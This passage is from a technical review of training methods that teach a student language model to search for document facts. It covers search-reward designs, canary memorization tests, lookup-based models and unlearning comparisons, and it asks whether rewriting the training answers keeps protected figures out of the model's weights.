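where R_correct is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R_match is the share of steps on which action matched belief, and λ is 0.1. A correct answer with two matching steps scores 1.1, or 1.05 if only one matches. A wrong answer always scores 0, so the student gains nothing by acting consistently on a mistaken belief.

Before each step, MetaRAG also randomly proposes either searching or answering and tells the student to check the proposal before deciding. The student still checks proposals after training but is no longer asked the belief question.

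MetaRAG raised a 3-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy to 41.7% with 1.60 searches per question, averaged over seven question sets. GiGPO, a general method for rewarding individual steps, reached 39.8% with 1.32 searches. The SAAS results aren't directly comparable because they used a more lenient measure of correctness.

The most useful results for target rewriting come from variants that changed what counted towards the reward.

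| Version | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| No reward for matching belief | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Discourages only over-search | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Discourages only under-search | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Rewards matching even when the answer is wrong | 39.6% | 1.12 |

The first four versions differ little in accuracy, but the number of searches nearly doubles from the third to the fourth. The belief reward therefore mainly affects how much the student searches. A developer who worries more about invented facts than about extra searches would probably prefer the version that discourages only under-search.

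The method depends on the student judging reasonably well which questions it can answer. A student trained on thousands of document-grounded answers might predict that it can answer confidently about the Kestrel-5, and answering would then match its prediction. The gate on correct answers would withhold the bonus if the student guessed wrong, but a lucky guess would still earn it.

*Search-G1* (2026) relies less on the student's self-reports. It reads two measures from the model's internal activations. One estimates whether memory is sufficient, and the other estimates whether the answer depends on the retrieved evidence. Search-G1 calibrates both measures using closed-book tests and tests that delete the evidence. It repeats the tests and recalibrates the measures as training changes the student, then uses them to reward necessary searches.

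### When saving searches rewards memory

Reducing over-search and keeping facts out of the weights can conflict. In the earlier example, a student that searches is right 85% of the time and receives a search penalty of 0.10, so its expected reward is 0.75. If it memorized the answers and was right 95% of the time without searching, its expected reward would be 0.95. Half of the 0.20 improvement comes from better accuracy, and half from avoiding the penalty. Even if memory were no more accurate than searching, the student would still get a higher reward by memorizing.

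Several designs favour fewer searches. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a method called IKEA that favours correct answers with fewer retrievals, though it also trains on a balanced mix of questions that do and don't need a search. Song and colleagues give a bonus to the correct answers that use the fewest searches. Removing this bonus increased searches per question by 10% on one test and 15% on another. Their method also includes the memorization step described earlier, so it is meant both to reduce searches and to store more facts in the model.

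The claim that search penalties increase absorption is an inference from these rewards. None of these experiments trains matched students with and without a penalty and then tests both closed-book on facts from the retrieved documents. The effect is also limited because, as with other rewards for correct answers, the figure 41 becomes more likely only if the student sometimes guesses it.

SAAS gives the student many chances to guess, because the student repeatedly attempts every question without search and trains on the results. In Tang and colleagues' preliminary study, the share of questions answerable without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The student may have absorbed new facts during training, but better reasoning or easier access to facts it had already stored could also explain the increase.

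Other work makes better recall a plausible explanation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on simple closed-book questions and forbids written reasoning, so that it can attribute improvements mainly to recalling facts. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains a model to search for information about images, reports that the model answers more questions correctly without searching after training, and attributes this to better recall and reasoning. But for a developer trying to keep a model from revealing a dangerous fact, making a weakly remembered fact easier to recall could be as bad as teaching the model a new one.

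Updating the search labels may add to the problem. Suppose a question about the Kestrel-4 is first labelled as needing a search, and the student gradually learns the figure. Once two closed-book attempts succeed, SAAS changes the label, and the student then loses reward for looking the figure up. This makes sense if efficiency is the only aim. But if the developer wanted the figure to stay in the report, the new label discourages the behaviour that target rewriting was meant to teach.

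The developer could avoid this by exempting questions about protected documents from search penalties and fixing their labels as "search needed". The developer would then use closed-book attempts on those questions only for testing, not for training. Fixed labels lowered accuracy by 3 points in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but they applied to every question, and the loss might be smaller if the developer fixed only a few. The developer could still penalize searches for stable, harmless facts, such as the number of watts in a megawatt.

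### When the search finds nothing

A student that searches at the right time must also handle failed searches. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) included failures in training. Its model looks up facts in a knowledge base, a structured collection of entries such as "Paris, population, 2,047,602". When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a relation token and the subject's name, and software inserts the value. The training loss excludes the returned values.

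In 10% of the training lookups, chosen at random, a token meaning that the lookup had failed replaced the value. This was meant to teach the model to continue from memory when the knowledge base had no answer.

They then tested the models on PopQA with every lookup failing, so the models had to fall back on memory. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 27.2%, almost the same as the 27.3% that the base model scored before this training. At all four model sizes, accuracy was within 1.4 points of the base model's.

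When a search finds nothing, the student should normally abstain. Falling back on memory makes sense if the aim is to keep writing when the knowledge base has gaps, but in target rewriting it would return the student to guessing about the Kestrel-5. An average accuracy of 27% is far too low to justify answering under a scoring rule that requires 75% confidence. The exception is a fact the student could already state reliably in a closed-book test, and even then it should say that the answer comes from memory and that the search found no source.

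Teaching the fallback could also cause absorption. If the training text states the correct value after the failure token, the example works like the original Kestrel-4 pair. With 10,000 lookups, there would be about 1,000 such cases.

A developer can keep the random failures and change what follows them. In one training example, the search would return the Kestrel-4 report and the student would answer "41 megawatts". In another, the same query would return nothing and the student would answer "I couldn't find a figure for the Kestrel-4." Since the question is identical, the student can tell which answer to give only from the search result. Training on the second example would also make the student less likely to give the figure when the report is missing, although KARLA doesn't test this.

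Empty results are the easy case, but most search systems return something even when it doesn't help. On the Google search questions, Labruna and colleagues' student was right 69.8% of the time with the passages supplied in the dataset, but 27.0% of the time with the top passage from their search system. The training examples of failed searches for the Kestrel-4 should therefore include some that return reports on pumps and other Kestrel turbines. The share of failures should probably depend on how often the real search system misses the answer.

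## Do search-call targets keep the documents' facts out of the weights?

Search-call targets probably keep most of the documents' facts out of the weights, as long as the student can copy each fact from a search result in its context. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers planted secrets in fine-tuning data or trained small models to look facts up in a database. None of these experiments used a teacher's document-grounded answers, so applying their results to Kestrel-4 takes some inference.

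### Planted secrets

Researchers can measure memorization by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data. They then know exactly which secrets the model could have memorized and how often each one appeared.

Schwarzschild and colleagues planted the four-digit codes described earlier as canaries. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' messages by topic, and added an invented customer name and a code to the targets of 64 training examples. In the visible version, the customer's message also contained the code, and in the hidden version, "[redacted]" replaced it. Repeats of the planted examples replaced ordinary examples, so every run was the same length.

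After training, they hid the code from the prompt and had the model score all 10,000 possible codes. Their measure, exposure, depends on where the correct code ranks:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r$$

where |𝒴| is the number of candidates and r is the rank of the correct one. A code in first place has an exposure of log₂ 10,000, or 13.29, which is the maximum. If the model knows nothing, the correct code is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so its median rank is about 5,000 and its exposure is about 1. Each extra point means that the rank has halved.

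They repeated the comparison with other models and tasks. The table gives median exposure with the code hidden at test time.

| Model | Training task | Code visible in training | Code hidden in training | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sorting bank messages | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances | 13.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | Questions about financial tables and passages | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 by 32 appearances | 13.29 |
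| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Finding items in screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances | 14.29 |

An exposure of 1.18 puts the correct code at about 4,400th out of 10,000. A GPT-OSS-20B model trained without any canaries scored 0.98, so 64 appearances with the code visible barely raised exposure. With the code hidden, median exposure was 3.95 after 4 appearances (about 650th place) and 8.90 after 8 (about 21st), and it reached the maximum after 16 (first place).

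The models in the visible condition had learned the task, but they hadn't learned which code went with which customer or screenshot. GPT-OSS-20B copied every code from the message, even when the researchers substituted a different one. The screenshot model copied 91.2% of the substitutes.

The screenshot codes were longer, and the ranking compared each with a random sample of 19,999 others instead of the trillions of possible codes. Ranking first in that sample is a weaker result than ranking first among all four-digit codes.

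The experiment on financial tables and passages looks most like training on document-grounded answers, because each prompt contained a document and a question about it. Three runs gave visible-code medians of 0.76, 0.81 and 1.07. But the secret was a reference number the researchers added to each example, and they measured memory of that number, not of the financial figures in the answers.

None of the inputs contained a search trajectory. The visible code was in a user's message or a screenshot, whereas the figure 41 would be in a search result partway through the student's own text. If the developer masks the result, the training loss treats the two the same way. A student trained to answer "41 megawatts" after a masked search result therefore seems likely to store little of the figure in its weights.

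This may not always hold. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto and colleagues, 2024), cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues, showed that models trained to answer questions about document images can reproduce training answers after the relevant part of the image is removed, even though those answers were visible in training. Perhaps these models read the images less reliably than the newer models above, which would have left more for them to memorize.

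### Why a visible answer leaves so little behind

The update rule given earlier suggests why. At each position in a saved answer, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score, or logit, is p − 1, where p is the student's probability for that token. The slope with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability. When p is close to 1, all these slopes are close to zero, so the position contributes almost nothing to the weight update.

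In the Kestrel-4 example, putting the report in a search result changed this slope for "41" from −0.999 to −0.05. If the student's probability then rises to 0.999 as it learns the format, the slope shrinks to −0.001. At that value, the slopes from 512 visible appearances add up to about half the slope from one hidden appearance.

Learning to copy the figure from the search result lowers the loss on every search trajectory in the training set, whereas memorizing the link between "Kestrel-4" and "41" lowers it only on questions about that turbine. Training should therefore improve copying quickly, leaving little error for memorization to correct.

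This explanation assumes that the student can find the figure. If the search returns ten long pages and the student gives "41" a probability of only 0.3, the slope is −0.7, not much less steep than with no report. Schwarzschild and colleagues make a similar point about the extreme case of a model with random starting weights, which might memorize even visible secrets because it hasn't yet learned to copy.

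A developer can check for this before training by running the student over each finished trajectory and recording the probability it assigns to each fact in the answer. If the probability is low, the student would partly have to memorize that fact. Shortening the search result to the relevant paragraph may be enough to fix this.

### Answers the student has to work out

Many good answers don't appear word for word in the search result. Suppose the report gives the Kestrel-4's output as 41 megawatts and its forecast as 38, and the question is how far the output exceeded the forecast. The target is "3 megawatts", which the student has to calculate.

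Schwarzschild and colleagues tested harder versions of this, in which the input contains an encoded form of the code. One encoding adds each digit to the one before it, keeps the last digit of the sum and replaces it with a fruit, so that 2893 becomes "cherry apple kiwi cherry". The input still completely determines the code, but the model can't just copy it.

Exposure after this kind of training usually fell between the visible and hidden results, and it generally rose as the transformation became more complicated. In the screenshot task, with four appearances per code, reversing the order of the characters gave medians of 1.2 to 1.9, close to plain copying. Moving each letter and digit four places along gave 3.05. Reversing all eight characters and moving them four places gave 8.76, compared with 14.29 when the code was hidden.

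In another test, two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters could turn every encoded training code back into digits after 64 appearances. They recovered none of 256 new binary codes and only four and five of the new fruit codes. They often got the leading digit of a new code right, but they had mostly learned which answer went with which familiar input.

A student that finds a calculation too hard may similarly learn to link a particular report to a particular answer. Subtracting 38 from 41 is much easier than converting binary numbers, so most students should treat it almost like copying. The risk is greater when an answer combines figures from several pages or converts between unusual units.

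The developer can reduce this risk by including the calculation in the target, for example "The report gives 41 megawatts against a forecast of 38, so it beat the forecast by 3." The student can copy the first two numbers, and the subtraction is easy. No one has tested whether this lowers exposure, but it should bring the probability of each token closer to 1.

### Models trained to look facts up

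The planted secrets were arbitrary codes. The closest evidence about real facts comes from work on limited memory language models (LMLMs), which learn from the start of training to get facts from a database. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) built LMLMs by adding lookups to about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

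Each lookup names an entity and a relation, and the database returns a value. The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes "Napoleon was born on", followed by a lookup for Napoleon's birth date, the returned value "August 15, 1769", and then the original date. The loss excludes the returned value but includes the date that follows it. This matches the search trajectory in which the result is masked and the answer is trained.

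GPT-4o annotated the first documents. The researchers then discarded the 10% of lookups that a second model found hardest to predict, partly because GPT-4o had sometimes used information from later in the document, which is the same problem as a search query that gives away the answer. They trained a smaller model on the cleaned examples and used it to annotate the rest of the text. The resulting database held 54.6 million facts.

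With the database available, these small models were much more accurate than ordinary ones trained on the same text. At 382 million parameters, 31.9% of the claims in their biographies were correct, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model and 34.0% for the far larger Llama 2 7B. On questions about obscure people and things, accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 22.7% for the ordinary model.

These figures show that the models use the database well. Zhao et al. and Feldman et al. also retested their models with lookups turned off, which tests what remains in the weights. The table compares the results with those of ordinary models trained on the same text. T-REx is a set of factual sentences for the model to complete. The last row comes from models trained on 90 billion tokens of web pages instead of Wikipedia.

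| Lookup model | Test | Ordinary model | Lookup model, lookups off | Lookup model, lookups on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | Biographies | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
| LMLM, 382 million | T-REx | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million | Biographies | 10.0 | 18.7 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million | T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million | PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 46.5 |
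| Co-LMLM, 360 million | TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 31.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web pages | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 9.2 | 36.9 |

Both kinds of model depend on their lookups, but they still get some facts right with lookups turned off. On T-REx, the LMLM then scored about three quarters as high as the ordinary model, and the Co-LMLM nearly three fifths as high. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since the start of a sentence often narrows down the possible endings. The annotation also missed some facts, which the models could then learn in the usual way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

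Co-LMLM is stricter about what it trains on, leaving the fact itself out of the loss and not repeating it afterwards, like a trajectory that stops at the search result. That may be one reason it retained less factual knowledge on T-REx. But it also moved many more facts into its store, about 240 million items compared with 145 million for a rebuilt LMLM, so we can't tell from this comparison how much difference repeating the value makes.

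On TriviaQA, the ordinary model scored only 7.5 after training on Wikipedia alone, so there was little knowledge for masking to keep out of the lookup model, which scored 6.0. With the web pages, the ordinary model scored 18.6 and the lookup model 9.2, which is better evidence that masking reduced absorption.

The biography scores are harder to interpret because the Co-LMLM beat the ordinary model even with lookups off. A model can improve its score by making fewer specific claims, which is a possible but untested explanation.

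### Fine-tuning on lookup targets

One experiment by Zhao and colleagues is closer to target rewriting than the rest of their work, because it started from a finished assistant. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, so no model could have known the facts in advance.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was first trained on lookups in Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned for five passes on the author questions, with the facts in the answers rewritten as lookups. For comparison, an ordinary version was trained on the original answers. During training, the ordinary model soon predicted the facts that the database was supposed to supply. The lookup model's loss on the tokens for those facts stayed high, which suggests that it had learned to look up the facts without memorizing them.

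They then removed the facts about 5% of the authors from the database and compared the lookup model with one never trained on those authors. The benchmark's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference.

| Method | Forget quality | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, nothing removed | 1.33 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.60 |
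| Ordinary fine-tuning, then a training method for forgetting (NPO) | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Lookup fine-tuning, then deleting the facts from the database | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The lookup model passed, and the ordinary fine-tuned model failed by a huge margin. NPO also passed but made the model less useful. This is the best direct comparison of ordinary answers with lookup targets on new facts, and the lookup targets did better.

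This result still comes from only one model, with a billion parameters. A p-value of 0.31 also doesn't prove that nothing remains, because a test can miss a small difference. Some of the benchmark's measures use the probability of a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that these probabilities aren't directly comparable when only one model's reference answers contain lookups.

KARLA gives a little more support, since its models recalled about as much with every lookup failing as they had before learning lookups.

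### Deleting a fact and asking for it

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested the released 382-million-parameter LMLM one fact at a time. They asked the model for each fact with the database intact, then deleted the fact from the database and asked twice more, once with retrieval on and once with it off. A correct answer with retrieval off would have to come from the weights or a lucky guess.

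They did this 12,228 times, wording each question six ways. With the fact deleted and retrieval off, the model answered correctly in 0.11% of the tests, or about 14 times.

With retrieval on, it did so more often, and the rate depended on what else was in the database. Besides the released database, they built small ones about countries, politicians and sports, each in four versions.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
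|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | One entry for each fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one example from the Noise version, the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States had been deleted, but another entry still gave it as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The lookup found that entry, and the model answered correctly.

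The average for Noise combines very different results for countries and politicians. The model still gave the deleted answer about 35% of the time for countries. It almost never did for politicians, but its score on them was almost zero even before the deletion.

The retrieval-on results measure what the student can look up rather than what its weights store. If someone deletes the Kestrel-4 report but leaves a press release that quotes it, the student can still find the figure. A developer can fix that by deleting the press release, without retraining.

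The 0.11% rate is more relevant to absorption, but it probably understates how much the weights hold. The LMLM had completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences with its database off. That test used different facts and more lenient scoring. It counted an answer that appeared in the first five content words, whereas the audit required an exact match. On one set of prompts about countries, none of the audit's responses matched exactly, but they contained an average of 18% of the words in the correct answers.

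A failed lookup may also keep the model from using what it remembers. In an example from Raeesi and Roed, the lookup returns "unknown" when retrieval is off. A model that has learned to copy whatever a lookup returns could then write "unknown" even if it had some memory of the fact.

Nearly a quarter of the 12,228 tests used databases on which the model was right at most about 1% of the time before any deletion, so they had little chance of detecting anything. The audit also doesn't compare the LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size or rank the correct answer against alternatives. It shows that the LMLM seldom states a deleted fact, which matters to someone running the model, but it doesn't rule out weaker traces of the kind that exposure can detect.

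Co-LMLM passed the same TOFU test after Feldman and colleagues deleted entries from its store, but they didn't measure leakage fact by fact, so there is no Co-LMLM figure to compare with the 0.11%.

### How facts can still get in

Even if copying from a visible result leaves almost nothing in the weights, a real training set will contain examples where the student can't copy. The table lists the likely causes.

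| Problem | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The fact appears before the search | The query already contains "41 megawatts" | Write queries from the question alone |
| The rewriting misses an answer | Another question about the turbine keeps its original target | Search every target for the protected figure |
| Software shortens the result | The passage exceeds a length limit and loses the sentence with the figure | Check the shortened text, not the original page |
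| The result supports only part of the answer | The page gives the output, but the answer also names the test site | Remove any claim that no result supports |
| The answer takes difficult reasoning | The student must combine figures from three reports | Write out the steps |
| The student reads private details it doesn't need | The passage names the injured engineer | Remove the name before training |

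The answers the developer fails to rewrite could easily matter most. Suppose 1,600 training questions ask about the Kestrel-4's output and the developer rewrites 99% of the answers correctly. The remaining 16 targets still give the figure without the report. Sixteen hidden appearances were enough for GPT-OSS-20B to reach the maximum median exposure, although a natural fact may not behave exactly like a random code.

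The name in the last row poses a different risk, because the student never trains on producing it. Even when masked, the name can influence the weight updates from later tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite work by Szep and colleagues (2026) on the leakage of personal information that appears in the inputs but never in the targets. If the student doesn't need a name, deleting it is safer than relying on the mask.

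### A sound test

No published experiment seems to have trained one student on a teacher's document-grounded answers and another on search-call versions of the same answers, then compared what the two could recall. The studies above provide most of what such a test would need.

The developer could start by inventing 300 turbines and writing a trial report for each, with outputs chosen at random from 1,000 possible figures, such as 41.7 megawatts. The student can't already know these figures or infer them from the turbines' names. A teacher then answers questions with the reports in view, and the developer makes the search-call versions in the usual way.

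Four students, all starting from the same weights, would train on different versions of the data:

- the original answers, which measure absorption under plain imitation
- search trajectories with a masked result and a trained answer
- search trajectories that stop at the query
- the same general training data with no turbine questions, as an untrained control

Each turbine should appear equally often and at the same points in training for the first three students. Training one student on a mix of all the versions would take less compute, but the results could be misleading. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on codes that appeared four times, median exposure was 3.95. When they mixed in codes that appeared up to 64 times, the median for the four-appearance codes rose to 13.29. The mixed runs also contained more planted examples overall, so it isn't clear which change caused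 the rise.

After training, the developer turns search off and asks every student for the figures. Removing the search tool may not be enough, because a student trained on trajectories might write a query anyway. Feldman and colleagues dealt with this by making the tokens that start a lookup almost impossible to produce, so their model had to continue in plain text.

The questions should include the wording used in training, several paraphrases, and a sentence to complete, such as "In trials, the Kestrel-4 reached". A reversed question, "Which turbine reached 41.7 megawatts?", is also worth including.

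For each question, the developer records what the student writes and where it ranks the correct figure among all 1,000 candidates. The rank matters because a student that has learned to search or abstain may write "I don't know" while still giving the correct figure the highest probability. With 1,000 candidates, the maximum exposure is 9.97, and a student with no knowledge of the figures should have a median exposure of about 1. The developer checks this against the control, because a model may give some numbers higher probability for reasons unrelated to the reports.

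The developer should also turn search back on and replace the report with one that gives a different figure. A student that uses the search results will answer with the new figure. If it still gives the old one, it has probably memorized that figure.

| Student trained on original answers | Student trained on search trajectories | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the control | Same as the control | The rewriting prevented measurable absorption |
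| Well above the control | Above the control, but lower than plain imitation | The rewriting helped, but some facts got in |
| Well above the control | About the same as plain imitation | The figures are probably leaking through queries or missed answers |
| Same as the control | Same as the control | There was too little repetition to tell |

If the result matches the last row, the developer can repeat the test with each turbine appearing more often. Comparing the two kinds of trajectory would also show whether training on the answer adds to what the student stores.

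The number of facts tested limits how much a result of zero recall can show. If a student writes none of 300 figures correctly, its true recall rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). That may be good enough for figures that are merely likely to change, but for dangerous information the developer would want to test far more facts with a wider range of prompts, because other prompts might elicit facts that these missed.

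The test should also use the same learning-rate schedule as the real training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they appeared early in training and 13.29 if they appeared late. When the learning rate declined towards the end, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones. A developer who planted all the turbine reports at the end of a run with a declining rate could therefore conclude that the student had absorbed almost nothing, even though it would clearly have absorbed the same reports if they had been placed earlier.

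## When does another remedy work better than rewriting the answers?

If the finished student will always have documents in its prompt, training it with documents in the prompt is simpler than rewriting its answers. If the developer wants the student to learn the documents' facts, rewriting hinders that, and the developer needs a way to protect what the student already knows. Other remedies train the student on its own answers or limit which weights training can change.

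### Giving the student the documents

*RARE* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the teacher's answer and adds the documents the teacher read to the student's training prompt. For the Kestrel-4, the student would read the trial report and the question, then train on "The Kestrel-4 turbine reached 41 megawatts in trials." Software uses the question itself as the search query, so the student writes no query that could leak the figure.

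They split an answer into knowledge k (the facts) and reasoning r. Without documents, the loss on question x is

$$-\log p_\theta(k \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, k)$$

With the retrieved text R(x) in the prompt, it becomes

$$-\log p_\theta(k \mid x, R(x)) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, R(x), k)$$

The first term shrinks because the student can read the facts, so more of the remaining loss comes from reasoning. In a test of this, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model received growing portions of the retrieved text, and its loss on names and similar terms in the teacher's answers fell as the portion grew. The method masks the documents from the loss but not the facts that the answer repeats, so it relies on the student copying those facts from the documents, as does training on the answer in a search trajectory.

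The teacher, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B, had up to eight attempts at each question. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical, legal and financial tests, calculated from the individual scores. Every student had access to retrieved documents during the tests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 63.7 | 58.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning, written and learned without documents | 68.1 | 69.9 | 66.6 |
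| RARE | 74.8 | 75.4 | 73.6 |

RARE scored 5 to 7 points higher than training without documents. But the teacher in that baseline (second row) had no documents either, so the comparison doesn't include a student trained on answers based on documents it couldn't see. Wang and colleagues also report no closed-book scores for RARE-trained students. The planted-secret experiments suggest that such students would store little of what they copied, but nobody tested this on the RARE-trained students.

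A student trained by this method always has the report in its prompt, so it gets no practice at saying "I don't know" when the report is missing. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*. They used GPT-3.5 to write a short passage of background knowledge for each training instruction that needed it, and three multiple-choice questions to test whether the student knew the material. If the student failed, they added the passage to the prompt, discarded the example or replaced the answer with a refusal.

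They then tested the students on ordinary questions. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to contain a factual error, averaged over four question sets.

| Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Pythia 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Passage added to the prompt | 68.1% | 39.4% |
| Example discarded | 62.0% | 38.1% |
| Answer replaced with a refusal | 54.4% | 37.0% |

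Adding the passage helped Llama-2 a little and made Pythia slightly worse. Refusals had the lowest error rate for both models, though the measure favours them because a refusal contains almost nothing that could be false. For Llama-2, their lead over discarding came entirely from one set of 100 questions. Students trained with the passages stayed the most helpful. These models are old, but the result fits the averaging argument that a student doesn't learn to admit ignorance if none of its training answers do.

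A developer could combine the two remedies by including the report in most training prompts and pairing some prompts that lack it with abstentions.

### Training on the student's own answers

In the pilot study for FLAME, a model learned better from biographies it wrote itself than from ones written with retrieval. Lin and colleagues then based a full training method on that result, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

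They started with 3,200 instructions and human-written answers, and used a model to identify the instructions that needed facts. For those, they replaced each human answer with ten answers from the untuned model, which had five similar examples in its prompt. They kept the human answers for creative and conversational instructions.

The second stage was preference training. For each factual instruction, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers, and a checker split them into claims and looked for evidence in retrieved text. The most accurate answer was paired, as the preferred one, with the least accurate. The training data excluded pairs whose answers differed too much in helpfulness. The rest of the data was ordinary preference pairs, which reward helpfulness.

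| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Factual score | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME fine-tuning and preference training | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

The full method scored 5.6 points higher than standard training, with slightly more correct facts and 6.5 fewer wrong ones per biography. On general instructions, a judging model preferred its answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make it less helpful. When the researchers instead mixed human and model answers for every instruction, without deciding which ones needed facts, the fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate and clearly less helpful.

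This approach can train the student on its own wrong answers. A student that guesses 38, 41, 44 or 47 megawatts for the Kestrel-4 would train on all four figures in the first stage, because the factual checker comes in only later. It would learn few new facts but would keep guessing.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared FLAME's first stage with several ways of editing the original answers. One keeps only claims to which the student assigns a high enough probability. Another, Recall Rewrite, asks the student five closed-book questions about each claim, samples two answers to each question, and removes claims the student can't recall consistently. If too little remains, the target becomes a refusal. Recall Rewrite is thus a form of target rewriting applied claim by claim, and it kept about 79% of the claims that required knowledge.

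They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version and asked it for 500 biographies. The last column is calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| Student's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
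| Originals, improbable claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

Training on the student's own answers gave no improvement here. Perhaps a small model's answers contain more false claims than those of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Becker and colleagues didn't test FLAME's preference training. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also halved the supported ones. Removing improbable claims seems better for a developer who can't accept many refusals, because it cut unsupported claims by about a third and removed almost no supported ones.

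### Training only where the student can succeed

Hossain and colleagues found that about 70% of the student's attempts in ordinary self-distillation never reached a correct answer, often because they ran out of space. The teacher could see a solution hidden from the student, which helped most on those attempts, so most of the training pushed the student to imitate an advantage it couldn't have.

The OASIS method samples eight attempts at each problem and checks the final answers. It trains on the shortest correct attempt and skips the problem if none is correct. The teacher gets another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. Using a failed attempt matters little because the teacher's predictions depend only weakly on the extra text when the student is already on a correct path.

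| Qwen3 model | Before training | Ordinary self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| 4 billion | 59.9 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| 8 billion | 62.6 | 62.8 | 65.8 |

These are averages over three mathematics competitions. The gain from ordinary self-distillation nearly disappears in the largest model, while OASIS keeps a gain of 3 to 4 points at every size. OASIS has a smaller lead when ordinary self-distillation trains on more problems. With 12,800 problems and a written solution for each, ordinary self-distillation scored 63.6 at 4 billion parameters and 64.8 at 8 billion. OASIS trained on about 3,200 problems without written solutions, but generated 51,200 attempts instead of 12,800.

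OASIS suits skills better than facts because its check can let a lucky guess, such as 41 megawatts for the Kestrel-4, into the training data. A developer using OASIS for facts should require most attempts to be correct, which turns the check into the closed-book test used for target rewriting.

### Limiting what the weights can learn

A developer can also keep the targets unchanged and freeze some of the weights. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on their mixture of known and unknown facts, training only the attention layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

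They contrasted it with a form of self-distillation that has a different purpose from the ones described so far. Its teacher has no documents or solutions. It is a frozen copy of the student, taken after one pass over known facts, and it keeps later training from changing the student's predictions too much:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the answers. The second measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets its weight.

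| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Small add-on weights (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no new facts in the data | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Freezing and self-distillation both protect old facts, but freezing blocks almost all absorption of new ones, while self-distillation hardly reduces it. Self-distillation therefore suits a developer who wants the Kestrel-4's figure in the weights, and freezing might suit one who wants it kept out. LoRA also trains few weights but, unlike freezing, it absorbed just as much as full training.

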